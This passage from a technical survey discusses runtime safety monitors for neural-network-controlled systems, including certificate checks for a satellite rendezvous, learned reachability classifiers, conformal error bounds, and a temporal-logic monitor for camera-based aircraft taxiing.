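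They trained four certificates of different sizes, ran SEEV on each before the flights, and then ran the monitor from 323 random starting states. The lookahead ranged from 40 to 200 steps (4 to 20 seconds). The last column gives the figure for runs without an alarm, followed by the figure for runs with one.

| Certificate (layers × neurons per layer) | Offline result with SEEV | Runs with an alarm, 40 steps | Runs with an alarm, 120 steps | Runs with an alarm, 200 steps | Average time per check, 200 steps |
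|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 × 8 | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 × 16 | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 | 4.0 / 7.8 ms |
| 16 × 16 | invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 68 | 181 | 4.4 / 8.9 ms |

The counts for the 8 × 16 certificate contain an error. At 200 steps, Henzinger and colleagues list 142 runs without an alarm, which brings the total to 306 instead of 323. The whole row of runs without an alarm is identical to the row for the 16 × 16 certificate, so it was probably copied by mistake.

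The average check times were all under 16 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But Henzinger and colleagues do not name the computer or report the longest check times. The averages at 160 steps reached 10.4 milliseconds, so a check that took ten times as long would miss the deadline. The pavement robot's slowest lookup took far more than ten times its average. Slow checks are most likely near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor has to verify many pieces, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect real-time performance.

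For small certificates, the monitor can use more total computing time than an offline proof, even though each check takes only a few milliseconds. The offline proof of the 2 × 8 certificate takes 50 seconds, about as long as 12,000 checks. At ten checks per second, the monitor would exceed that time within about 21 minutes of flight, if both ran on the same computer, and it would have covered only the states near one path. Zhang and colleagues report even shorter offline times of 9.8 and 60.1 seconds on a desktop computer for rendezvous certificates of the same two sizes. Their certificates were trained separately, so the times are not directly comparable.

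The 16 × 16 certificate is also weak support for the monitor. SEEV found the certificate's flaw in six seconds, and an engineer would normally retrain such a certificate instead of flying with it. The 8 × 16 certificate is a better example, because the offline check returned no result in two hours but the monitor found violations during flight.

It is unclear how many of the alarms were useful, because Henzinger and colleagues do not report how many of the flights with alarms would have become unsafe without an intervention. For the 16 × 16 certificate, the share of runs with an alarm rose from 1.5 per cent with a 4-second lookahead to 56 per cent with a 20-second one. As with the Turtlebot, some of the extra alarms may come from the growing set of reachable states. If thrust can act in any direction, the resulting uncertainty in position grows roughly with the square of time, so it is about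 25 times as large after 20 seconds as after 4. The monitor therefore checks many pieces that the satellite would never have approached.

### What a pass guarantees

A certificate verified everywhere keeps the plant safe indefinitely, as long as the controller satisfies its conditions and the plant model is correct. Passing a local check shows that the plant is safe only for the lookahead period, assuming the measurement is accurate and the model's predicted set contains the plant's next states.

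What a pass means also depends on which commands the check covers. Henzinger and colleagues write the conditions in terms of the controller's actual command, but the monitor has only limits on those commands, not the controller itself. They do not specify whether the monitor checks that every command within the limits is safe or only that at least one is.

For the vehicle near the wall, full braking satisfies the condition everywhere, while coasting violates it on the boundary at any speed above zero. A check that all commands satisfy the condition would therefore fail, but a check that at least one does would pass even if the network never brakes. SEEV uses the second kind of check. If the monitor does too, a pass near the boundary shows only that a safe command exists, and a filter must still ensure that the controller issues one.

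An alarm also helps only if the fail-safe has time to act. Henzinger and colleagues propose choosing h to allow for this, for example by setting it to the time a vehicle needs to stop. They acknowledge that this may not be enough when the plant is already close to leaving the safe region, which they call a fundamental problem of runtime monitoring. Their monitor does not check whether the fail-safe could still recover the plant, and they report no experiment in which a fail-safe took over.

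*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) verifies a safety certificate V offline for one fixed backup controller. If V(x) ≤ 0, that controller keeps the plant safe from state x. On board, a filter predicts the next state x′ under the network's command. If V(x′) ≤ 0, the filter allows the command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately, while the plant is still in a state from which the controller is proven safe. The check needs only one evaluation of the plant model and one of the certificate, with no search through linear pieces.

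This again requires the offline proof that Henzinger and colleagues wanted to avoid. Also, the proof applies to a ReLU network that approximates the plant under the backup controller, so an approximation error could invalidate it unless the designer adds a margin.

### When the plant or the surroundings change

Three studies from late 2026 address certificates that no longer match reality, but none repeats the satellite experiment or measures its worst-case running time on a flight computer.

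*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), co-written by all three satellite-study researchers, covers plants with random behaviour. Its certificates must decrease on average, so a single increase does not show that a certificate is invalid. The monitor instead collects evidence by placing imaginary bets against the certificate.

In one example, a robot at each step either moves a small distance towards its target or slips back by the same distance. The certificate is valid if the robot slips at most a quarter of the time. Each slip scores 0.75 and each forward step scores −0.25, so the average score is zero if the robot slips a quarter of the time. The monitor starts with one unit of money. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the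 expected amount stays the same. If it slips half the time, the money typically grows twentyfold in about 32 steps.

The monitor raises an alarm at 20 units. As long as the certificate is valid, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the robot runs. This limits false alarms, but the monitor can still miss a violation or detect it late. In a simulated building that lost 12 per cent of its heating, the best version of the monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, but only after a median of 732 observations. At the satellite's rate of ten observations per second, that would take more than a minute. When another controller lost 5 per cent of its effect, every version missed the violation in more than half of the runs. Unlike the satellite monitor, this kind of monitor can detect that a plant model is wrong, but it may be too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

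Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar betting method that needs no plant model in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. They tested it with a robot controller that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Evaluating the certificate and updating the bets took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, and combining the alarms with a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support, not that the robot is about to enter an unsafe state.

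A new obstacle can also invalidate a certificate. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the certificate in a box around the obstacle and keep the old one elsewhere. They first adjust only the certificate's last layer, which they can do by solving a linear program because the output depends linearly on that layer's weights. If this fails, they also adjust the controller inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both the certificate and the controller there. A separate check makes sure that the old and new certificates fit together where the plant enters and leaves the box.

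On a workstation with 32 processor cores, the first repair took 50 seconds to 16 minutes on four small benchmarks. Later repairs could reuse the previous one and usually took 11 to 86 seconds. Retraining everything for the first obstacle took 19 to 25 minutes on three of the benchmarks and did not succeed within the two-hour limit on the fourth. Retraining also did not succeed within that limit for any of the later obstacles in the published comparison.

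Repairing the certificate is worthwhile when the obstacle stays in place. Over 200 runs on one benchmark with three new obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, and every run succeeded. A shield that corrected individual commands took 573 seconds, and 97 per cent of the runs succeeded. But even the fastest repair takes more than a hundred control periods of 0.1 seconds each, so the vehicle needs another way to avoid the obstacle when it first appears.

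## Monitors trained on reachability results computed in advance

An engineer can also do the slow analysis before deployment and store the answers in a form that the onboard computer can read quickly. The engineer picks a large number of states, labels each one safe or unsafe by reachability analysis, and trains a small neural network to reproduce the labels. In operation, the monitor runs this network on the current state and does no reachability analysis. The developers of ACAS Xu compressed their table of advice into networks for a similar reason.

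Yel, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Assured runtime monitoring and planning*, took this approach for autonomous vehicles that face disturbances and sensor noise. They consider reachability analysis powerful for planning safe motion but hard to run on board when a vehicle's equations of motion are complicated. Yel (2023), in *Safe and Generalizable Autonomy under Uncertainty*, describes a solution in which neural networks imitate the safety decisions of reachability analysis and verification tools ensure safety. Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the wider project, in which vehicles use approximate reachable sets to replan a mission under way, and a deep network replaces the full calculation to save computing resources.

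Query time depends only on the size of the monitor's own network. Looking five seconds ahead takes no longer than looking one second ahead. Checking a state close to an obstacle also takes no longer than checking one far away, whereas tools that split the problem take longer near obstacles.

### Labels from a slow tool

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) worked out the training procedure in detail in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*. Hybrid systems can switch between modes, as a car does when it changes gear. A state counts as unsafe if the system can reach a forbidden state from it within a time limit.

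To label a state, the solver dReal first tries to prove that no forbidden state is reachable from it. If that fails, it tries to prove that one is. Phan and colleagues planned to label a state unsafe if both attempts failed, but this never happened in their experiments. If the plant has only one possible future from each state, a simulation is enough to label the state.

The choice of training states affects what the network learns. Phan and colleagues sampled states evenly across the state space, in equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, or according to how often the plant visits them. Because unsafe states can be rare, the team also ran the plant's equations backwards from forbidden states. Every state reached this way within the time limit leads to a forbidden one.

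They tested the method on six models. A query took about 1 millisecond, a hundredth of the cruise controller's period. The best network for each model correctly labelled 99.25 to 99.98 per cent of the test states. The dangerous errors are misses, in which the network labels an unsafe state as safe. Misses made up 0 to 0.33 per cent of the test states, and further tuning cut the highest rate to 0.15 per cent.

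### What a miss rate of 0.2 per cent can hide

These rates are shares of all test states, not just the unsafe ones, so they can make the monitor look better than it is. For example, the vehicle that brakes at 2 metres per second squared and must stay at least 1 metre from a wall is safe at distance d and speed v if d is at least 1 + v²/4. A trained monitor might classify it as safe if d is at least 1 + 0.9v. The two rules nearly agree, but above 3.6 metres per second the monitor allows too little distance.

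If the test states are spread evenly over distances of 1 to 11 metres and speeds of 0 to 4 metres per second, 0.19 per cent of them are misses. However, only 13 per cent of the states are unsafe, and the monitor misses 1.4 per cent of those overall and 10 per cent at the top speed. A vehicle that approaches the wall at 4 metres per second gets its alarm at 4.6 metres, needs 4 metres to stop and ends up 0.6 metres from the wall. It therefore breaks the rule on every such approach, despite the monitor's low overall miss rate.

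Phan and colleagues reduce misses in two ways. They search for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe, add them to the training data and retrain it. They also shift the threshold for classifying a state as safe. In the example, requiring 0.4 metres more distance removes every miss but raises the share of states that cause a false alarm from 4.9 to 8.7 per cent.

A test without any misses doesn't prove that the monitor has none. If 10,000 independently sampled states produce no miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

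### Verifying the monitor's network

A proof has to cover all the states between the samples. In the example, a verifier could check the box of states with distances from 4.6 to 4.8 metres and speeds from 3.8 to 4 metres per second. The monitor's score, d − 1 − 0.9v, lies between 0 and 0.38 in this box, so the monitor classifies the whole box as safe. Reachability analysis of the same box under full braking shows that the vehicle may stop only 0.6 metres from the wall, so the proof fails and the designer knows where the monitor is wrong.

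Four of Yel's co-authors also worked on a way to bound networks with S-shaped neurons. As Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, explain, the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation, so a tool made for plants can analyse it. For a neuron with input z, let g start at 0.5 and follow

dg/dt = z · g(1 − g).

After one unit of time, g equals the sigmoid of z, so if z is between 1 and 2, g ends between 0.73 and 0.88. The Penn group's tool Verisig turns a whole network into equations of this kind, joins them to the model of the plant and passes both to Flow*, an existing reachability tool. The group built Verisig for controllers, but a monitor's network poses the same problem of bounding outputs over a set of inputs.

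To show that the monitor never misses an unsafe state, the designer needs a proof that the network computes what is expected and a reachability proof for every box of states that the network may classify as safe. The boxes can be larger far from the danger zone, but their number still rises steeply with the number of state variables, as it does for grids of simulated states. Full verification therefore suits plants with few variables, for which a table of the answers might also fit on board.

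### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, try to recognise the network's errors. They train the network on labelled states, as Phan and colleagues did, then compare each new prediction with the network's results on held-out states, which have known labels but were not used in training.

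The comparison gives two numbers, confidence and credibility. Confidence is high if the label the network did not choose fits the held-out data badly. Credibility is high if the chosen label fits well, and low credibility suggests that the state is unlike the data. A second, simpler classifier learns from the network's errors on the held-out data which combinations of the two numbers to reject. The system can treat a rejected prediction as an alarm.

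Each prediction, including this check, took between 2 milliseconds and 0.3 seconds, and the time grows with the number of held-out states. The longest time equals three periods of the cruise controller. In tests, the rule caught every wrong prediction in five of six models, but this does not guarantee that it will catch every error elsewhere.

The check also shows where more training would help. Bortolussi and colleagues added states with doubtful predictions to the training data and retrained. A single round clearly improved accuracy and reduced the number of rejections. They also tried Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights, but these did worse on every relevant measure and needed careful tuning.

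### How conformal prediction bounds the error

The comparison with held-out states comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with almost any predictor. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, also apply it to monitors that predict a safety margin instead of a label. For a vehicle among obstacles, the margin can be its smallest distance from any obstacle over the horizon, with a negative value for a collision.

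Suppose such a monitor predicts the margin for nine held-out states, and reachability analysis supplies the true values. Subtracting the true margin from the predicted one gives these errors in metres, in order of size:

−0.30, −0.12, −0.05, 0.00, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.60.

A positive error is dangerous because it means the monitor overestimated the margin. The designer wants a bound that holds at least 80 per cent of the time. With n held-out states and a permitted error rate α, the designer takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 0.22. The monitor therefore subtracts 0.22 metres from every prediction. If it predicts 0.50 metres, it reports a margin of at least 0.28 metres, and if it predicts 0.20 metres, it raises an alarm.

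If the new state comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds 0.22 only in ninth or tenth place, which happens at most two times in ten. This argument requires no assumption about how the network works or how large its errors usually are, but an error rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 held-out states.

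The bound applies to a single check and is an average over all states. At ten checks per second, an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows about six errors in a ten-minute drive. A designer can instead record the largest error in each of many complete drives and apply the same rule to those largest errors. The bound then covers a whole drive, but 99.9 per cent certainty requires 999 recorded drives.

Because the error rate is an average, errors can also be concentrated where they do the most harm, such as at the vehicle's top speed. Calibrating only on unsafe states bounds the share of these states that the monitor misses, but it can still miss more of them at high speeds than at low ones.

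### When operation differs from the data

Cairoli and colleagues state that the bound assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the held-out and new values is equally likely. Independent samples from one fixed source satisfy this assumption, but a vehicle in operation often does not produce such samples.

Suppose the vehicle carries a heavier load than it did in the data, making each prediction 0.3 metres more optimistic. Seven of the nine errors in the example, rather than one, would then exceed the 0.22-metre correction. The monitor would still report its 80 per cent bound, although that bound would now fail most of the time.

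The mix of situations can also change, even if the vehicle does not. A monitor calibrated mainly on open roads may later be used much more often on narrow ones. The monitor itself can change the mix, because each takeover by the backup leads the vehicle to states it would not otherwise have visited. Successive states in a drive also resemble each other, so a thousand states from one drive carry much less information than a thousand from separate drives.

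Low credibility reveals some of these changes, but credibility computed from the network's own output can miss others, because the network's output may show just as much confidence for a state unlike any in its training data. Penn Engineering's project therefore includes separate statistical monitors that detect shifts between training and operation. These can indicate that a bound no longer applies, but only after collecting observations.

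If the plant model is wrong, held-out data labelled using the same model cannot reveal the error. With the same settings, the pavement robot strayed by less than a metre in simulation but by several metres in reality. A network that had learned perfectly from that simulation would have reproduced the error. Measurements from the real vehicle can reveal it, but unsafe examples are difficult to collect that way.

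Vehicles also do not measure everything the monitor needs. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) is about monitoring with partial and noisy measurements, which *Learning-Based Approaches* also covers. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis*, Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan consider a vehicle whose position and velocity can be measured but whose steering and throttle cannot. They estimate the probability of each possible input from noisy measurements and combine it with reachable sets computed in advance. On recorded flight data from a Talon drone, their method gave accurate collision warnings up to six seconds ahead.

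### Hamilton–Jacobi value functions on a grid

The labels so far describe what the plant will do under a given controller. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the method that Weekly and Bayen ran on a Jetson, asks whether any controller could still keep the plant safe. It assigns each state s a value V(s), the smallest margin that the best possible controller can maintain from there on. In discrete time and without disturbances, *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the rule

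V(s) = min{h(s), max V(next state)},

where h(s) is the present margin and the maximum is over all permitted commands. A negative V means that no command can prevent a violation.

Suppose a cart must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step after each move. At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 4 metres per step, its current margin is 9 metres. Under full braking it passes through distances of 6, 3 and 1 metres and stops at 0, so V is −1. From 12 metres at the same speed, it stops at 2 metres, so V is 1.

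A monitor can store these values on a grid and look them up during operation, which takes very little time, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, three variables need 100³, or one million, values, which take up 4 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Six variables need 100⁶, or a trillion, values and 4 terabytes, about 31 times the memory of a Jetson Thor. By contrast, a network with six inputs and two layers of 64 neurons needs fewer than 5,000 numbers.

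Computing the values is just as demanding. On a Jetson AGX Thor, Weekly and Bayen took 355 milliseconds to compute them for three variables with 101 points per axis. At the same speed per point, a trillion points would take about four days, if they fitted in memory. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, so going from 51 to 101 points per axis increased the number of points eightfold but the computing time twelvefold.

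Engineers have therefore usually spent minutes or hours computing the grid before deployment and left it unchanged in operation. Weekly and Bayen object that the stored result is out of date as soon as the wind, the obstacles or the plant differ from those in the calculation. For small problems, their solver can recalculate it during operation. On the Thor, this took 29 milliseconds for three variables with 51 points per axis and 54 milliseconds for four variables with 31 points per axis. Both fit within a 100-millisecond control period, but the second grid is coarse. They leave to future work a comparison of recalculated, stored and learned values as safety filters on a robot.

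### Learned value functions

A network can also learn V without first storing a full grid. DeepReach trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states. Weekly and Bayen describe the result as fast to query but harder to certify. Later methods give the network inputs that describe current conditions, or correct its values during operation with small grid calculations.

Reinforcement learning is another option when the state has too many dimensions for a grid. The network learns a value Q(s, a) for each command a in state s, and V(s) is the largest of them. Training usually includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which gives distant events less weight:

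V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ · min{h(s), max V(next state)}.

This makes the learning stable but can make an unsafe state look safe. For the cart at 10 metres, a γ of 0.9 gives a value of +0.86, so a monitor would classify the state as safe even if the network had learned the formula perfectly. With a γ of 0.99, the value is correctly negative, at −0.80. Training adds further errors.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses such values for a robot hand that turns an object to a chosen position. The filter can either switch to a learned backup when a violation is imminent or adjust the ordinary command as little as necessary. Both versions depend on the same estimate, so neither helps if the network gives a dangerous state a positive value.

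*Designing Latent Safety Filters* extends the approach to robots that use cameras. A pre-trained vision model condenses each image into a list of numbers, which the value function takes as its state. A reachability tool would need equations for how these numbers change as the robot moves, but engineers can't write those equations down as they can for a cart or a car.

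## Taxiing by camera: monitoring when the input cannot be modelled

An aircraft that taxis by camera has equations of motion, but no equations describe the images its neural network receives. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), by He and Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center, examines such a system. A camera on the right wing of an uncrewed aircraft films the runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line). A simple controller turns the two estimates into steering commands while the aircraft rolls at a constant low speed. The experiments used the X-Plane flight simulator.

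The aircraft's motion is easy to analyse because two state variables describe it, one fewer than for the Turtlebot. But a closed-loop analysis also requires the set of all inputs the network may receive in a given state. Five ranges of numbers describe this set for the cruise control, whereas the aircraft's set contains every image the camera could take from a given position, in any light and weather, with or without skid marks on the runway.

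Giving each pixel a range of values doesn't usefully model the camera's input, because the white centre line can appear almost anywhere in the image and nearly every pixel would need a range from dark to bright. Those ranges would allow almost any image, including random noise, so the network could output almost anything. Narrow ranges around a single image cover slight noise but not a shadow across the runway.

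The racing-car monitor avoided this problem by checking the network's command rather than its input. But that monitor used a laser scanner to detect the car's surroundings. The taxiing aircraft gets its position from the camera network, so a monitor that uses the same estimate will have the same errors.

### Proofs about generated images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway images. They trained it on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, using a standard method in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from the training images. To make a proof feasible, they shrank the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour (216,000 values) to 8 × 16 in grey (128 values), as *Scalable Surrogate Verification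 of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes.

The generator receives four numbers: the cross-track error, the heading error and two free variables. The free variables account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with only four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle.

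Katz, Corso and colleagues then divided the aircraft's possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted values of the free variables. They used these angles and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They then worked backwards from the cells outside the runway to find every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

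The proof succeeded for every position on the runway if the heading error was reasonably small. The inconclusive cells were near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. Starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reached a region around the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there.

These results hold only for images the generator can produce. Because the generator has four inputs, its images form a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image will almost never lie exactly on it. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. Small distances suggest that the generator is realistic, but they don't guarantee that the controller reacts the same way to a real image and its nearest generated one. The team also limited the free variables to between −0.8 and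 0.8, instead of −1 and 1, because the generator produced faulty images at the extremes. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a generator whose free variables stand for physical conditions such as lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of those conditions instead of a range of arbitrary numbers. For taxiing, the paper compares only image quality. Its smallest model, with 50,000 parameters, reproduced unseen simulator images more faithfully than the original generator, which has 2.76 million.

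They tested their verification method on a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. With an older generator for grey images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. Most of these collisions are unavoidable, because the car can brake at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared and no controller could stop it in time from almost a third of the starting states.

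The calculation took 1,043 hours on an H100 data-centre graphics processor, or about six minutes per cell. The car's controller acts every 0.05 seconds, so it acts more than 7,000 times in six minutes. The time per cell also varied widely. The 2,669 cells that an earlier method had already verified took less than 14 seconds each on average, while the 3,868 it had left unresolved took about 16 minutes each. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used their own generator and had resolved 82 per cent of the cells after 550 hours. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee links the generator to the camera it replaces.

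### Finding the safe region by simulation

He and Schumann test the complete loop of simulator, camera, network and controller instead of trying to describe the set of images. They use the results to set up a monitor. Each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time. Testing every combination of 20 starting positions, 20 headings and 20 times of day would take 8,000 runs, or almost 17 days.

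Their program SYSAI, short for System Analysis using Statistical AI, needs fewer runs because it chooses them one after another:

1. Run some simulations and record the largest cross-track error in each.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts this error from the starting conditions and estimates its own uncertainty. The model consists of regression trees, which divide the conditions into regions and fit a simple formula to each.
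3. Choose new conditions for which another run would be most informative, especially near the safety limit.
4. Run the simulator with them, update the model and repeat.
5. Describe the boundary of the safe region by a simple shape, such as an ellipse, which a monitor can check with one inequality.

Suppose the limit is 12 metres. If the model predicts an error of 5 metres, give or take 1, another run under those conditions would add little. If it predicts 12 metres, give or take 2, a run would show whether the error exceeds the limit.

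In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), He, Schumann and Yu report that almost no runs kept the aircraft within 30 feet of the centre line, and about half kept it within 40 feet. Runs that started to the left of the line succeeded much more often than those that started to the right. A 40-foot (12.2-metre) limit suits only a wide runway. The runway that Katz, Corso and colleagues used has edges 10 metres from its centre line.

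The boundary is estimated from a limited number of simulation runs, so unlike an over-approximation, it can be wrong in either direction between the simulated conditions. He and Schumann describe the monitor's decision to activate a network as an "assured result", but the assurance can be no better than these simulations.

### Checking a formula as the aircraft rolls

The onboard monitor is R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. It reads signals such as the network's two estimates, the speed and the image brightness, and checks them against formulas in temporal logic. Such formulas combine ordinary conditions with statements about time. For example, a designer might require that whenever the cross-track error e exceeds 3 metres, it must return to 2 metres or less within 3 seconds:

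□(|e| > 3 → ◇[0,3] |e| ≤ 2).

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some moment within the next 0 to 3 seconds". A monitor can check this formula with a single timer. It starts the timer when the error exceeds 3 metres, unless the timer is already running, and clears it when the error is at most 2 metres. If the timer passes 3 seconds, the monitor raises an alarm. The table shows an invented trace with one measurement per second.

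| Time (s) | Error (m) | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | off |
| 1 | 3.4 | starts, 3 seconds left |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2 seconds left |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1 second left |
| 4 | 1.8 | cleared just in time |
| 5 | 2.5 | off |
| 6 | 3.2 | starts, 3 seconds left |
| 7 | 3.6 | 2 seconds left |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1 second left |
| 9 | 4.1 | alarm |

The error at second 2 also starts its own three-second deadline, but one timer is still enough. The monitor only has to track the earliest deadline, because a single return to 2 metres satisfies all of them. The memory needed therefore does not grow with the length of the drive. The disadvantage is that the alarm comes at second 9, three seconds after the aircraft crosses the 3-metre limit.

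Small differences in a formula can change what it detects. He and colleagues want an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees does not fall to 8 degrees within about ten seconds. They write this with the operator "until":

□(|he| > 10° U[0 s, 9 s] |he| ≤ 8°),

where he is the heading error. Under the usual definition of "until", the error must always be either at most 8 degrees already, or above 10 degrees until it drops to 8 or less. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so the printed formula would raise an alarm immediately. An "if … then" formula like the one for the cross-track error avoids this.

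Other formulas refer only to the past, so the monitor can evaluate them immediately. In a 2023 conference version of the study, He and Schumann give a rule for switching to a second camera network. The automatic steering must be on, the second network must have been inactive for the past 20 seconds, the time must be after 11:00, and the image must have been blurred throughout the past 10 seconds. The waiting times prevent rapid switching, but at 5 metres per second the aircraft rolls 50 metres before the blur can trigger a switch.

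R2U2 can also use Bayesian networks to calculate how likely a fault is from several uncertain observations. Suppose the lens is dirty on 1 per cent of drives, and a detector reports dirt on 90 per cent of dirty lenses and 5 per cent of clean ones. If the detector reports dirt, the chance that the lens is dirty is 15 per cent. If the neural network's estimates also jump around, which happens with 60 per cent of dirty lenses and 5 per cent of clean ones, the chance rises to 69 per cent, provided the two signs are independent among dirty lenses and among clean ones. In the 2022 taxiing study, He and colleagues did not use this feature and combined the results with true-or-false conditions.

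### Shadows, dirt and 28 rules

The 2024 study lists 28 rules for the monitor.

| Subject | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the aircraft | 8 | Near the right edge, the aircraft must not keep pointing right for 10 seconds |
| Safety of the network | 2 | The network must operate within the range of its training data |
| Performance of the aircraft | 3 | The aircraft must not swing from side to side |
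| Performance of the network | 6 | The estimates must neither freeze nor jump |
| Surroundings | 3 | The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Camera faults | 5 | The image brightness must stay within limits |
| Switching | 1 | The monitor must not switch back and forth too often |

The 10-second limit in the first example is generous, because an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees travels 8.7 metres sideways in that time.

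Several rules detect unfamiliar images indirectly. The network had trained only on images from 9:00. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway, which it had not done in the training images. SYSAI found that performance dropped sharply in these conditions, and He and Schumann turned this into the rule about operating hours. A clock is simple and reliable, but it can't detect an unfamiliar wet runway at noon. The chosen hours are also questionable, because the rule permits operation until 14:30, while the 2024 study reports that performance dropped after 14:00 and the 2022 study found it satisfactory only until about 13:00.

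He and Schumann also simulated camera faults, including images that were too dark or too bright, a fogged lens and dirt on the lens. They modelled dirt as a black square and moved it around the image. In most places the square did little harm, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

The monitor for this fault first locates dark patches with a conventional image-processing algorithm. It then compares their positions with SYSAI's map of sensitive regions and adds up the results to get a risk score. If the score stays high, the monitor switches to the second network. A monitor that reacted to every patch of a certain size would raise many false alarms, according to He and colleagues, because most patches are harmless.

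None of the three studies reports how many faults the monitor detected, how many false alarms it raised, or how much memory and time it used. Their experiments mainly test the networks and show where the rules come from. He and Schumann describe the extra computation as minimal compared with running the camera network. This is plausible because most rules need only a few comparisons per measurement, and R2U2 typically runs once or ten times a second and can run on a separate programmable chip.

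The 2024 study reads the signals only once per second, which limits what the monitor can detect. One rule covers rapid vibrations of the front wheel, but at that rate no method can reliably identify an oscillation faster than one cycle every two seconds.

A larger weakness is that many rules use the network's own estimates. If those estimates move smoothly towards the centre line while the aircraft drifts away from it, they may pass the rules about cross-track error, jumps and frozen values. Satellite navigation would provide an independent check, and He and Schumann include a navigation unit for some signals, but they treat its measurements as unverified. If every network fails its checks, a trusted fallback takes over. Suggested fallbacks for the 2022 version include estimating the position from past motion, or stopping and calling a remote operator. Stopping is a much safer option on a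 runway than in flight, provided no other aircraft is about to land.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

He and Schumann based their rules partly on 2021 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA asks developers to determine whether they have enough evidence about a learned function and, if not, to add measures that reduce the remaining risk. A monitor with a fallback is one such measure. The guidance covered systems that assist people, whereas an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself comes closer to what EASA calls advanced automation, in which people intervene little or not at all.

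Newer drafts cover this case. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In a separate proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, EASA set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still working to apply the proposed framework to individual areas of aviation.

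Torens and Gupta (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, summarise certification guidance as requiring supervision of the environment during operation and a check that conditions match the training data. Developers define the permitted conditions in advance, such as altitude, lighting, weather and time of day, and the monitor checks that the system is still operating within them. He and Schumann's rules on operating hours and image quality are checks of this kind.

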